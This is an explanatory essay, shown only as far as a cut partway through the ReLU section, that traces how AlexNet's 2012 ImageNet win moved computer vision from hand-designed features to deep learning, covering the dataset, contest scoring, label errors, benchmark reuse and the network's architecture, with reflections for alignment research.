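# AlexNet and ImageNet: how one result moved machine learning to deep learning, and what alignment research can learn from it

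## Exemplars, and image recognition before 2012

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students at the University of Toronto, developed it with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), an annual contest for image-recognition methods. The contest's usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a method's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reissue of their 2012 paper with a new prologue, reports a top-5 error of 15.3% for AlexNet and 26.2% for the runner-up. The historian Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before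 AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards. Most of machine learning later followed computer vision into deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

The episode matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Their field has not settled on its methods, or even on how to state its problem. Computer vision is a recent example of a field that changed its methods within a few years, apparently because of one result. Philosophers of science use the word "exemplar" for a result that other researchers go on to copy.

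### Exemplars and paradigms

An exemplar is a solved problem that a research community accepts and uses as the model for solving new ones. The idea comes from Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), though he settled on the term only in a 1969 postscript. Kuhn thought scientists learn their trade mostly by working through such problems, and much less by learning and applying rules.

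His own illustration comes from mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb a second slope to the height it started from, however steep that slope is. He learned to see a pendulum with a small bob as the same situation, since the bob also falls, gains speed and climbs back. Christiaan Huygens then took on a harder case, a solid pendulum whose weight is spread along its length. He imagined the solid body as many of Galileo's small bobs tied together, and supposed that the ties vanished in mid-swing. Each bob would then rise on its own, but their common centre of gravity could climb only to the height it had fallen from. Huygens used this limit to solve the problem.

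Finally, Daniel Bernoulli wanted to find the speed of water leaving a hole in a tank. He treated the particles of water like Huygens's untied bobs. In a very short interval, the centre of gravity of all the water, in the tank and jet together, drops a little. Bernoulli supposed that each particle then rises as high as its speed will carry it. He set the resulting rise of the centre of gravity equal to the drop, which gave him the speed of the jet.

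The three problems share a law, which physicists of the time stated as "actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn argues that this sentence alone would have been nearly useless to someone who had never seen the problems. Bernoulli learned from Huygens to see a water tank as a kind of pendulum.

A paradigm, in the broad sense, is the set of methods, standards and exemplars that a research community shares. Kuhn at first used "paradigm" both for this set and for a single solved problem, so he later called the solved problem an "exemplar". He wrote that an achievement could found a paradigm if it drew a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and left them plenty of problems to work on.

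Machine learning has few laws for an exemplar to illustrate, and researchers in the field usually copy a type of model. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, observe that researchers commit to a type of model, such as neural networks or decision trees, because of a few great successes. The researchers take those successes as evidence that the same type, with more work, will do well on many other problems.

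Preparadigmatic describes a field whose researchers do not yet agree on problems, methods or what counts as progress. Kuhn's example is optics before Newton. Some writers held that light consists of particles that bodies give off, others that it is a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others again that something leaves the eye. Each author had to start from the foundations, chose experiments to suit, and argued with the other schools as much as with nature. (Kuhn later conceded that each such school has a small paradigm of its own.)

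Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by the research group Dovetail, says this is because they have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although they roughly agree on which phenomena need explaining. Even that may overstate their agreement. According to *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, researchers often disagree about what the alignment problem is, and some doubt that the field will ever converge on one paradigm.

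Computer vision before 2012 was in a different position. It had a well-defined problem and a standard way of attacking it.

### The standard method: features by hand, then a classifier

The problem was image classification, in which a program receives a photograph and must return a label from a fixed list, such as "leopard" or "container ship". To the program, the photograph is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The same leopard produces quite different grids in sun and in shade, or from the side and from the front, and nobody has managed to write rules that identify the animal from the numbers.

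Researchers train programs on examples. People label a large collection of images, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. A good match on those images proves little, because a program with enough weights can memorise them, a failure called overfitting. Researchers therefore score the finished method on a held-out test set, which is used only for scoring and which the developers cannot use during development.

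Before 2012, few vision researchers trained their programs on raw pixels. According to lecture slides by LeCun (2013), the mainstream design for object recognition between 2006 and 2012 had a fixed first stage, a middle stage that learned from images without using their labels, and a final stage that learned from the labels.

The fixed stage measured features that experts had chosen. The best-known method is SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. It takes a small patch of the image and finds the direction in which brightness changes fastest at each pixel. It then divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of cells, groups the directions in each cell into eight ranges, and tallies each range, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. The method was attractive because a change of lighting or a small shift of the patch hardly alters the tallies. Another method, HoG (histograms of oriented gradients),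 tallies directions in much the same way. One photograph yields hundreds or thousands of these sets of tallies.

The middle stage combined the patch descriptions into a single list of fixed length. The simplest way is to sort a large pool of patches into groups of similar ones and then count how many of a new photograph's patches fall in each group. Fisher vectors keep more of the information. The designer first fits a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre and spread, to the pool of patch descriptions. For a new photograph, the program calculates how far the descriptions near each distribution lie from its centre on average, and how their spread differs from the distribution's. In effect, the list records how each distribution would have to shift and widen or narrow to fit the photograph better. With 256 distributions, and with each description first reduced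 to 64 numbers, the list has 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 entries.

The last stage was simple. LeCun's slides give it in one line:

y = sign( Σ Wᵢ Fᵢ(X) + b )

X is the image, the Fᵢ(X) are its features, the Wᵢ are weights and b is a constant. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and b, and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the total. A support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice, sets the weights to leave the widest possible gap between the yes and no examples. For a long list of labels, a designer trains one classifier per label and picks the label with the highest total.

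The labels therefore influenced only the last stage. If SIFT discarded information that distinguishes two breeds of dog, more labelled images could not recover it, and an expert had to think of a better feature. Speech recognition had a similar structure until 2011, with features suited to sound. *Learning Deep Hierarchies of Visual Features* (LeCun, 2010) states that researchers knew how to train good classifiers once they had the features, and that the next challenge was "to learn the features". LeCun was not a neutral observer, since he had worked on learned features since the 1980s, but his description of the standard method is accurate enough.

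### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. The input units represent the raw information, and the activity of each hidden unit depends on the activity of the input units and the weights of the connections between them (Hinton, 1992). Each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. For images, the input is the pixels and the last layer gives a score for each label.

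Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, presented an early machine of this type in 1958. It had one layer of adjustable weights. Networks with more layers could in principle do much more, but nobody had a good way to train them, and Hsu writes that AI researchers had largely given up on the approach by the early 1970s. These networks were hard to train because the labels gave only the correct final output, not what the hidden units in the middle should have done to produce it.

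Backpropagation solves this. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described it as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and the desired output. Hsu calls this a rediscovery. A longer treatment, *Learning Internal Representations*, measures the error for one example as half the sum of the squared differences, E = ½ Σ (t − o)², where t is the desired value of an output unit and o its actual value. The procedure computes how fast E changes with each weight, working backwards from the output, and then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers E.

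The smallest example of the steps has one input x = 1, one hidden unit h = w₁x and one output y = w₂h, with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. It leaves out the curve.

1. Forward: h = 0.5 and y = 1. If the desired output is 2, the error is ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5.
2. At the output, the error changes with y at the rate y − t = −1, so raising y lowers the error.
3. For w₂ the rate is −1 × h = −0.5. For the hidden unit it is −1 × w₂ = −2, and this is the missing information about what the middle of the network should have done.
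4. For w₁ the rate is −2 × x = −2.
5. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ rises to 2.05 and w₁ to 0.7. The output becomes 1.435 and the error drops to about 0.16.

A real network repeats this over many examples. Each layer reuses the rates from the layer after it, so a single backward pass gives the rates for every weight in the network. Rumelhart and colleagues were most interested in the fact that training leads hidden units to represent important features of the task without anyone designing those features. In vision systems, SIFT had done the job of representing features.

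### Convolution

If every hidden unit connects to every pixel, even a small grey image of 256 × 256 pixels requires 65,536 weights per hidden unit. What a unit learns about edges in the top left corner also doesn't help the network recognise edges in the bottom right. A convolutional neural network avoids both problems by applying the same small learned filter at every position of the image.

Suppose that an image has nine pixels, with 0 for black and 9 for bright, and that the filter covers four:

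```
image          filter        output
0  9  9        -1  1         18  0
0  9  9        -1  1          9  0
9  9  9
```

The filter starts over the top left corner of the image. Multiplying each pixel by the filter number on top of it and adding the products gives (0 × −1) + (9 × 1) + (0 × −1) + (9 × 1) = 18. One pixel to the right, the sum is −9 + 9 − 9 + 9 = 0. One row down from the starting position, it is 0 + 9 − 9 + 9 = 9, and at the last position it is 0 again. This filter detects vertical edges, so its output, known as a feature map, is large where a dark area is directly to the left of a bright one, half as large where that edge breaks off, and zero where the image is uniform.

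The filter has four weights, whereas full connections between the nine pixels and the four outputs would need 36. The saving grows quickly with the size of the image, since filters in practice are usually less than ten pixels on a side (*Image as Data*, 2018). A person chose the weights above, but a convolutional network learns them through backpropagation.

One layer applies many filters and produces a stack of feature maps. A filter in the next layer covers a small area of every map in the stack and adds up the results, so it can detect combinations of edges, such as corners. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes this arrangement. Many networks have a pooling step between such layers, which replaces each small neighbourhood of a map with its average or largest value, so that the exact position of a feature matters less. The design rests on two assumptions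 about photographs: related pixels lie close together, and the same patterns can appear anywhere. Krizhevsky and colleagues call these assumptions "strong and mostly correct".

The layout is older than the training method. In 1962 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of cell in the visual cortex: simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, and complex cells, which respond to it across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network, the neocognitron, with alternating layers modelled on the two types. LeCun's 2009 slides date this work to 1971–1982 and describe its learning as unsupervised: units competed to respond to patterns, without labels. From the late 1980s LeCun kept the alternating layers but trained all the filters together by backpropagation on labelled examples. He explained in the slides why the filters had to be learned: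 "We can't build the second layer features by hand!" An expert can design an edge detector, but hardly knows which combinations of edges to look for. LeCun's networks became very good at reading handwritten digits.

### A minority interest

Success with digits did not carry over to the rest of vision. According to Hsu, neural networks could not consistently beat other methods in the 2000s. People joked that putting "neural network" in a paper's title lowered its chances at Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine-learning conference.

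Part of the doubt was technical. Networks with many layers should have been the most impressive, but they had proved very hard to train in the 1980s, and many researchers concluded that training them from random starting weights was too difficult. Backpropagation trains a network by gradually reducing its error. LeCun (2010) listed reasons why this is hard in deep networks, including an error surface with flat spots, saddle points and no single valley. SVMs avoid this problem because their training has one lowest error, which standard methods can find. LeCun added that networks with many narrow layers trained badly. Short, wide ones trained well, but with a fixed first layer they were not very different from SVMs. He also thought that the fear about large networks was overdone, and that backpropagation worked well on convolutional networks for reasons theorists did not understand well. This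 was a fair defence, but it was unlikely to persuade researchers whose SVMs already worked.

The few researchers who persisted with neural networks, among them Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, put much of their effort into learning features from unlabeled images. A timeline by LeCun (2013) lists convolutional networks for object recognition that combined unsupervised and supervised training in 2009 and 2010, and purely supervised ones only in 2012.

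The other part of the doubt was about what should count as a contribution to vision research. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton open their 2017 prologue with a paper by LeCun and his collaborators that the leading computer vision conference had rejected about four years before. They say it was rejected because it used neural networks and so could not help anyone learn how to build a vision system. They do not name the paper. This is a guess, but it may have been the paper on scene labelling that LeCun (2012) and collaborators released that February, in which a convolutional network trained on raw pixels helps assign every pixel to an object.

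The winners wrote this account, and it does not include the reviewers' own. The reviewers' objection, as reported, had some merit. If the purpose of the field is to understand how seeing works, we learn rather little from a large set of weights trained by backpropagation, whatever the error rate. According to the prologue, most vision researchers at the time believed that a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task in detail, and assumed that a network would never learn to classify objects in natural images from labelled examples alone. The first belief is partly about what good work is, so a low error rate does not refute it, but the second is a prediction that results can test.

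For most of the 2000s nobody could test the prediction properly. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that, in hindsight, deep networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. The usual collections of labelled images held tens of thousands of pictures, and the hand-designed features did well on collections of that size.

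## ImageNet as a test that rival methods shared

Fei-Fei Li thought these collections were too small. As a doctoral student at Caltech, she had built one of the standard ones, Caltech 101, which had about 9,000 images in 101 categories. She had noticed that recognition methods did better when trained on more images and more varied ones. In January 2007 she became a professor at Princeton, and she soon began a far larger collection, ImageNet. She wanted it to include every kind of object that people commonly encounter, and one estimate put the number of kinds a person can recognise at about 30,000. This account comes from Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which relies heavily on Li's memoir.

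Li's colleagues were doubtful, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label millions of images. Colleagues also doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images. Their doubt was reasonable for the standard method, because its hand-designed features could not improve with more examples.

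### Building the dataset

Li's group took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific. A husky is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a canine, and so on up to mammal. WordNet also separates the meanings of a word, so pictures of river banks and financial banks go in different categories.

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009, *ImageNet*) collected pictures for each category by typing its synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so they added words from the parent category ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. Only about one in ten search results showed the right thing, and most of the work was removing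 the wrong pictures.

The ImageNet team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, to label the images. Workers saw a batch of candidate images with the definition of a category and marked each image that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Using the marketplace cut the labeling time from an estimated 18 years to about two.

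Workers made mistakes and disagreed about fine distinctions, so one vote per image was not enough. The number of votes needed also varied by category, since almost anyone can recognise a cat but few people can recognise a Burmese cat. Deng and colleagues therefore had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images from each category, and used the results to estimate the probability that an image was correct after fewer votes. If two workers had accepted an image and nobody had rejected it, that probability was 97% for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". A third vote to accept raised the probability for "Burmese cat" to 90%. For the rest of the category, they collected votes on each image until the probability passed a set threshold.

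A separate group of people then checked images from 80 categories and found that an average of 99.7% were correctly labeled. ImageNet grew from 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories in 2009 to 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether cleaning the images improved recognition. Their simplest program labeled a new photograph by a vote among the 100 most similar pictures in ImageNet. On 16 kinds of animal, it did better with the cleaned images than with the raw search results. This was modest evidence for such a costly project, and the paper was presented as a poster rather than a talk at the leading vision conference of 2009.

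### The contest and its scoring

To draw attention to the dataset, Li turned part of it into an annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account, describes the rules. The organisers chose 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, so "dog" and "husky" could not both be on the list. For 2012 they supplied 1,281,167 labelled training images, with 732 to 1,300 per category. They also supplied a validation set of 50,000 labelled images, which teams could use to check their methods during development.

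The 2012 test set held 100,000 images, 100 per category. Some accounts give 150,000, which was the size of the 2010 test set. The organisers collected the 2012 images specially for the contest, so nobody could have found them in the published ImageNet. Teams received the images without labels, ran their programs on them and sent their answers to a server. They learned their results only when the competition closed. The organisers published the test labels after the 2010 contest, but kept test labels secret from 2011 onwards.

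Each image had one official label, although many photographs show more than one thing. The organisers give the example of a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple and has the label "strawberry". A program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake, but it has no way of knowing which fruit the label names. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image, and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label. In symbols,

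error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where N is the number of test images and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not.

Suppose a program's guesses for the fruit picture, from most to least confident, are Granny Smith, fig, strawberry, lemon and pomegranate. The values of d are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The smallest is 0, so the picture adds nothing to the top-5 error. Top-1 error is the share of images on which the most confident guess is wrong. It uses only the first value, which is 1, so the picture counts as an error on that measure. A top-5 error of 25% on the 2012 test set means the right label was missing from the five guesses for 25,000 of the 100,000 images. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%, and one entry in 2014 scored exactly that.

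The first contests also used a measure that penalized mistaking a dog for a container ship more heavily than mistaking it for another breed of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues found that all three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error.

### Where the format came from

Contests of this kind began outside computer vision. American funders lost patience with speech recognition in the 1970s, partly because they had no good way to tell progress from an impressive demonstration. When DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, returned to the subject in the 1980s, it had the groups it funded work on the same recordings. A government standards laboratory, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored their programs on recordings the groups had not used.

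Researchers later called this arrangement the common task framework. It consists of training data that every competitor can use, a task with a numerical score, and a referee who holds back the test data. DARPA wanted it for funding decisions, but researchers soon used it to judge which results to believe. From the late 1980s, a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, gave machine-learning researchers small datasets for comparing their methods. In computer vision, the PASCAL VOC challenge ran yearly from 2005, with 20 categories in its later years, and the ImageNet organisers based much of their design on it.

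A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule for comparing different methods. It is useful to a divided field because the score depends only on a program's answers. In speech recognition, some groups wrote down rules from phonetics, while others fitted statistical models to recordings and cared little about phonetics. They could count how many words each program got wrong without settling that dispute. An entry to the ImageNet contest was likewise a list of labels for each test image. Researchers who built Fisher vectors disagreed with those who trained convolutional networks about where features should come from, but both could produce such a list. The objection that had led reviewers to reject the paper by LeCun and his collaborators also could not affect an entry's score.

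The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) that in machine learning "anything goes" on the training data, while an "iron rule" applies to the test data. Competitors still have to agree that the task is worth doing well.

### The first two contests

Eleven teams entered in 2010. The winner, a team led by NEC Labs America, had a top-5 error of 28.2%. It used SIFT and a second hand-designed feature, and classified images with an SVM. Xerox Research Centre Europe came second with Fisher vectors and an error of 33.6%, and the weakest entry had an error of 78.7%. The organisers' paper gives classification results for only four teams in 2011. Xerox won that year with a compressed version of its Fisher vectors and an error of 25.8%.

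Both winners therefore used the standard method, and the best score improved by 2.4 percentage points in a year. The comparison is rough because the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests, in part to remove scenes such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline. Li recalls wondering whether "ImageNet was too much for most algorithms to handle". At the end of 2011, the evidence favoured her critics. Research groups were using the dataset, but a hundred times more data had not produced anything close to a hundred times more insight.

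For 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which brought the number of breeds to 120. The best entry with hand-designed features that year had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The standard method may have stopped improving, or the test may only have become harder because dog breeds are difficult to tell apart.

### Errors in the labels

A contest can settle a dispute only if its score measures what the competitors think it measures, and wrong labels can distort the score. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images used from 2012 to 2014 by hand and found five errors, or 0.3%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 0.8%. Errors at that rate could change the order of two entries with similar scores, but they could not create a gap of ten points.

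However, Mechanical Turk workers only confirmed that an image contained the object named by a proposed label; they did not choose the label themselves. Careful workers would also have accepted the picture of the strawberry and the apple under "apple". A precision of 99.7% therefore means that the named object is nearly always somewhere in the picture, but it may not be the main object or the one that most people would name.

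Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, used human studies to examine the effects of this procedure. They conclude that it can cause a systematic mismatch between the benchmark and the real task it stands for, and that the best models exploit some of the resulting biases. Such biases matter more than random mistakes when comparing methods, because random mistakes count against every method about equally. A program can learn a consistent bias in the labels from a million training images and then use it on the test set, and a network that learns all its features from labelled images has more opportunity to do so than a system whose features are fixed. These biases probably explain little of the 2012 gap, but the organisers' check of 1,500 images could not have detected them.

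Allowing five guesses only partly solves the problem of crowded pictures, because a photograph of a desk may contain more than five objects from the list. It also helps a program that can identify a dog as a terrier but can't tell which breed, since the program can name five terrier breeds. Top-5 error is therefore a lenient measure, but it is equally lenient for every entrant.

Random label errors matter less than most people would expect. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for a benchmark is to collect only one label per image. The money saved can buy more images, which are needed because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. The ImageNet test set was large enough for its purpose, since on 100,000 images chance moves a score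 near 26% by only about 0.3 points in either direction.

### One test set, used many times

That margin applies to a program whose makers have never seen the test results. Imagine 1,000 programs that all have a true error of 26% and make their mistakes independently. The luckiest would have an error of about 25.5% on the same 100,000 images, and its makers would announce an improvement. If they then tuned that program further and kept every change that lowered the error, they would gradually fit it to chance features of those images. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, and textbooks advise withholding the test set during development to prevent it.

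The 2012 contest was fairly safe from this, because the labels were secret and the results came at the end. Later ImageNet results were less safe. The test set stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, and most published papers reported scores on the 50,000 validation images instead, whose labels anyone could download. Researchers tuned their models on those images for years, so much of the progress they reported might have been limited to those images.

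To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new set by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. They took photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the original images, and used only those uploaded in the same period as the originals. They had at least ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each image, with nearly the same instructions as before, and mixed in original validation images to measure how often workers accepted them. Then they picked ten new images per category with a similar spread of acceptance rates, removed by hand those that didn't match their category, and ran more than sixty existing models on the resulting 10,000 images.

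The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's most confident guess is right, for four of the models. PNASNet and ResNet-152 are convolutional networks that are newer and much deeper than AlexNet.

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
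| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

Every model did much worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 points. For the best model, the fall in top-5 accuracy, from 96% to 90%, was equal to about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet led the Fisher vectors by 21.4 points on the old images and by 19.9 on the new ones. (Recht and colleagues had to write their own Fisher vector program, and its top-5 accuracy was 17% below the published figure for 2012, so these gaps exaggerate AlexNet's lead over its actual rivals.)

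They split the fall into three parts. Let S be the old test set and D the whole population of images from which it came, let S′ and D′ be the new ones, and let L be a model's error on each. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket, L(S) − L(D), is the effect of tuning on the old test set, and is the only one that would discredit the benchmark. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The third is the random sampling error in the new test set, which is about one point at most for 10,000 images.

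No single model can separate the effect of tuning from the difference in difficulty, but a series of models can. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were the cause, their advantage over earlier models should shrink on fresh images. The opposite happened. The results lie close to a straight line,

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with accuracy in percent. For ResNet-152 this predicts 66.7%, against a measured 67.0%. Because the slope is above 1, each point gained on the old images was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones.

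Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder, and they had direct evidence that small choices in the procedure could make images harder. When they built another set from the images that workers had accepted most often, the models scored on average 2.1 points higher than on the original. With an intermediate rule, they scored 3.2 points lower. All of these sets contained correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy varied between them by 14 points, about as much as accuracy varied among nearly all the networks that came after AlexNet.

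Some of the fall in accuracy remains unexplained. Workers accepted the images in the main new set slightly more often than the originals (73% of the time against 71%), yet the models classified them less accurately. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points. But such an effect would not change the models' ranking, which was what mattered to researchers choosing between methods.

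### Why rankings hold up

The new test set was meant to resemble ImageNet, so it could not show whether the ranking depended on that kind of picture. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, therefore made a dataset that matches ImageNet in scale but differs drastically in other respects. They took the main network designs developed for ImageNet and trained each from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar amount. All of them were neural networks, so the experiment does not compare learned features with hand-designed ones. The rows for AlexNet and the Fisher vectors in the table above give that comparison on fresh images.

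Hardt concludes from results like these that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models. The accuracy figures rarely carry over to another dataset, even a similar one. If he is right, we can't infer much from the 2012 error rates of 15.3% and 26.2% about how often either program would have been wrong on someone's holiday photographs, but we can have some confidence that the program with the lower rate would have made fewer mistakes.

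It is less clear why the rankings survived so much tuning. "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", Hardt writes of benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Recht and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that researchers mostly pay attention to a result when it beats the previous best. Hardt and Avrim Blum had earlier shown that a contest can stay reliable through a great many attempts if it reports only such improvements, because competitors then learn little about the individual test images. The other is that the models people train are fairly similar, which leaves fewer ways to exploit a test set than the number of possible networks would suggest. The experiments with the new images do not favour either explanation. In his book, Hardt gives most of the credit to the research community's habits and little to its statistical methods.

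Hardt does not expect the same stability from benchmarks for language models. The ImageNet contest gave every team the same training images and a single task. Developers train language models on vast collections of web text, so a weaker model can rank higher because its training data happened to resemble the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. He is less hopeful about rankings that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change which strong model comes first.

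## How AlexNet worked and what it scored

Li's colleagues had doubted that any algorithm could make use of so many images. Sutskever thought neural networks could, because he believed their performance would keep improving with more data. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, who was very good at making programs run fast on graphics cards, to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky already had a program that trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories. He extended it to use two graphics cards at once, ran it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year changing the settings and retraining. Years later, Hinton said that Sutskever thought they should do it and Krizhevsky made it work.

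### One photograph, eight layers

A photograph of a leopard might be 500 pixels wide and 375 high. The program shrinks it until the shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 256 × 256 square. It then subtracts from each pixel the average value at that position over all the training images, and does no other preprocessing. The network receives a 224 × 224 patch of the square, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

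The first layer has 96 filters. Each one covers 11 × 11 pixels in all three colours, so it has 363 weights, and it moves across the patch four pixels at a time. That gives 55 × 55 positions per filter and 290,400 numbers in the 96 feature maps. (An 11-pixel filter moving in steps of four fits evenly into 227 pixels but not into 224, so the program presumably padded the edge of the patch.) The filters started as random noise. After training, most responded to edges of a particular angle and width, and others to blobs of colour. SIFT, a hand-made feature, also measures the direction in which brightness changes.

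Pooling, which in AlexNet keeps the largest value in each small window, shrinks each map from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27. The second layer applies 256 filters of 5 × 5 to the result, and pooling then reduces its maps to 13 × 13. The third, fourth and fifth layers have 384, 384 and 256 filters of 3 × 3, with no pooling between them.

Each successive layer responds to a larger part of the photograph, even though the filters get smaller, because its inputs already summarize patches of the photograph. Based on the published sizes, a value in the first layer depends on a square 11 pixels wide, a value in the second on a square 51 pixels wide, a value in the third on 99 pixels, and a value in the fifth on 163 pixels, which could hold most of the leopard.

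A last round of pooling leaves 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. The final three layers are fully connected, which means that every unit receives every number from the layer before. Layers six and seven have 4,096 units each. Layer eight has 1,000, one for each category in the contest. Its outputs can be any numbers, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

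Here zᵢ is the output for category i. With only three categories, and outputs of 3 for leopard, 1 for jaguar and 0 for container ship, softmax would give 84%, 11% and 4%. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average log probability of the correct label. The five most probable categories are the network's five guesses. In one test image shown by Krizhevsky and colleagues, of a leopard, the other guesses were all cats.

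The 4,096 numbers from layer seven replace the features that experts used to design. Krizhevsky and colleagues took several test images and found the training images with the most similar numbers in that layer. For an elephant, they found elephants in various poses, although the images had little in common pixel by pixel.

### Where the 60 million parameters are

Each filter in the first layer has 363 weights and a bias, a constant that the filter adds to its weighted sum. The 96 filters therefore have 96 × 364 = 34,944 parameters. In layer six, each of the 4,096 units has 9,216 weights, one for each input, and a bias, so the layer has 4,096 × 9,217 = 37,752,832 parameters. The table gives the same calculation for every layer.

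| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,944 | 0.06% |
| 2, convolutional | 256 of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,456 | 0.5% |
| 3, convolutional | 384 of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,120 | 1.5% |
| 4, convolutional | 384 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,936 | 1.1% |
| 5, convolutional | 256 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,624 | 0.7% |
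| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 | 37,752,832 | 61.9% |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,781,312 | 27.5% |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,097,000 | 6.7% |
| Total | | | 60,965,224 | 100% |

The three fully connected layers hold 96% of the parameters, but they do little of the work. A convolutional filter uses its few weights again at every position, so the five convolutional layers perform about 666 million of the roughly 724 million multiplications for one patch, or 92%. Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, describes the same imbalance in the convolutional networks of the time generally: about 5% of the parameters and 90–95% of the computation are in the convolutional layers. (The team's slides for the 2012 contest workshop, which share the title *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, put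 AlexNet's connections at 630 million, without the working.)

Krizhevsky and colleagues write that no convolutional layer contains more than 1% of the model's parameters. That is slightly wrong, since the third has 1.5% and the fourth 1.1%. They used the figure to argue that depth matters, because removing any one of the middle layers raised top-1 error by about two percentage points while removing hardly any parameters. The correction doesn't undermine this argument, but the third layer also does about a fifth of the multiplications. Removing it therefore reduces computation as well as depth, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

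### Rectified linear units

The paper presents four features of the architecture in order of importance, as the team judged it, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU) comes first. The name refers to the fixed curve that each unit applies to its total, x. The usual curves were tanh(x) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which both flatten out when x is far from zero. AlexNet uses

f(x) = max(0, x)

so a total of 3 stays 3 and a total of −3 becomes 0.

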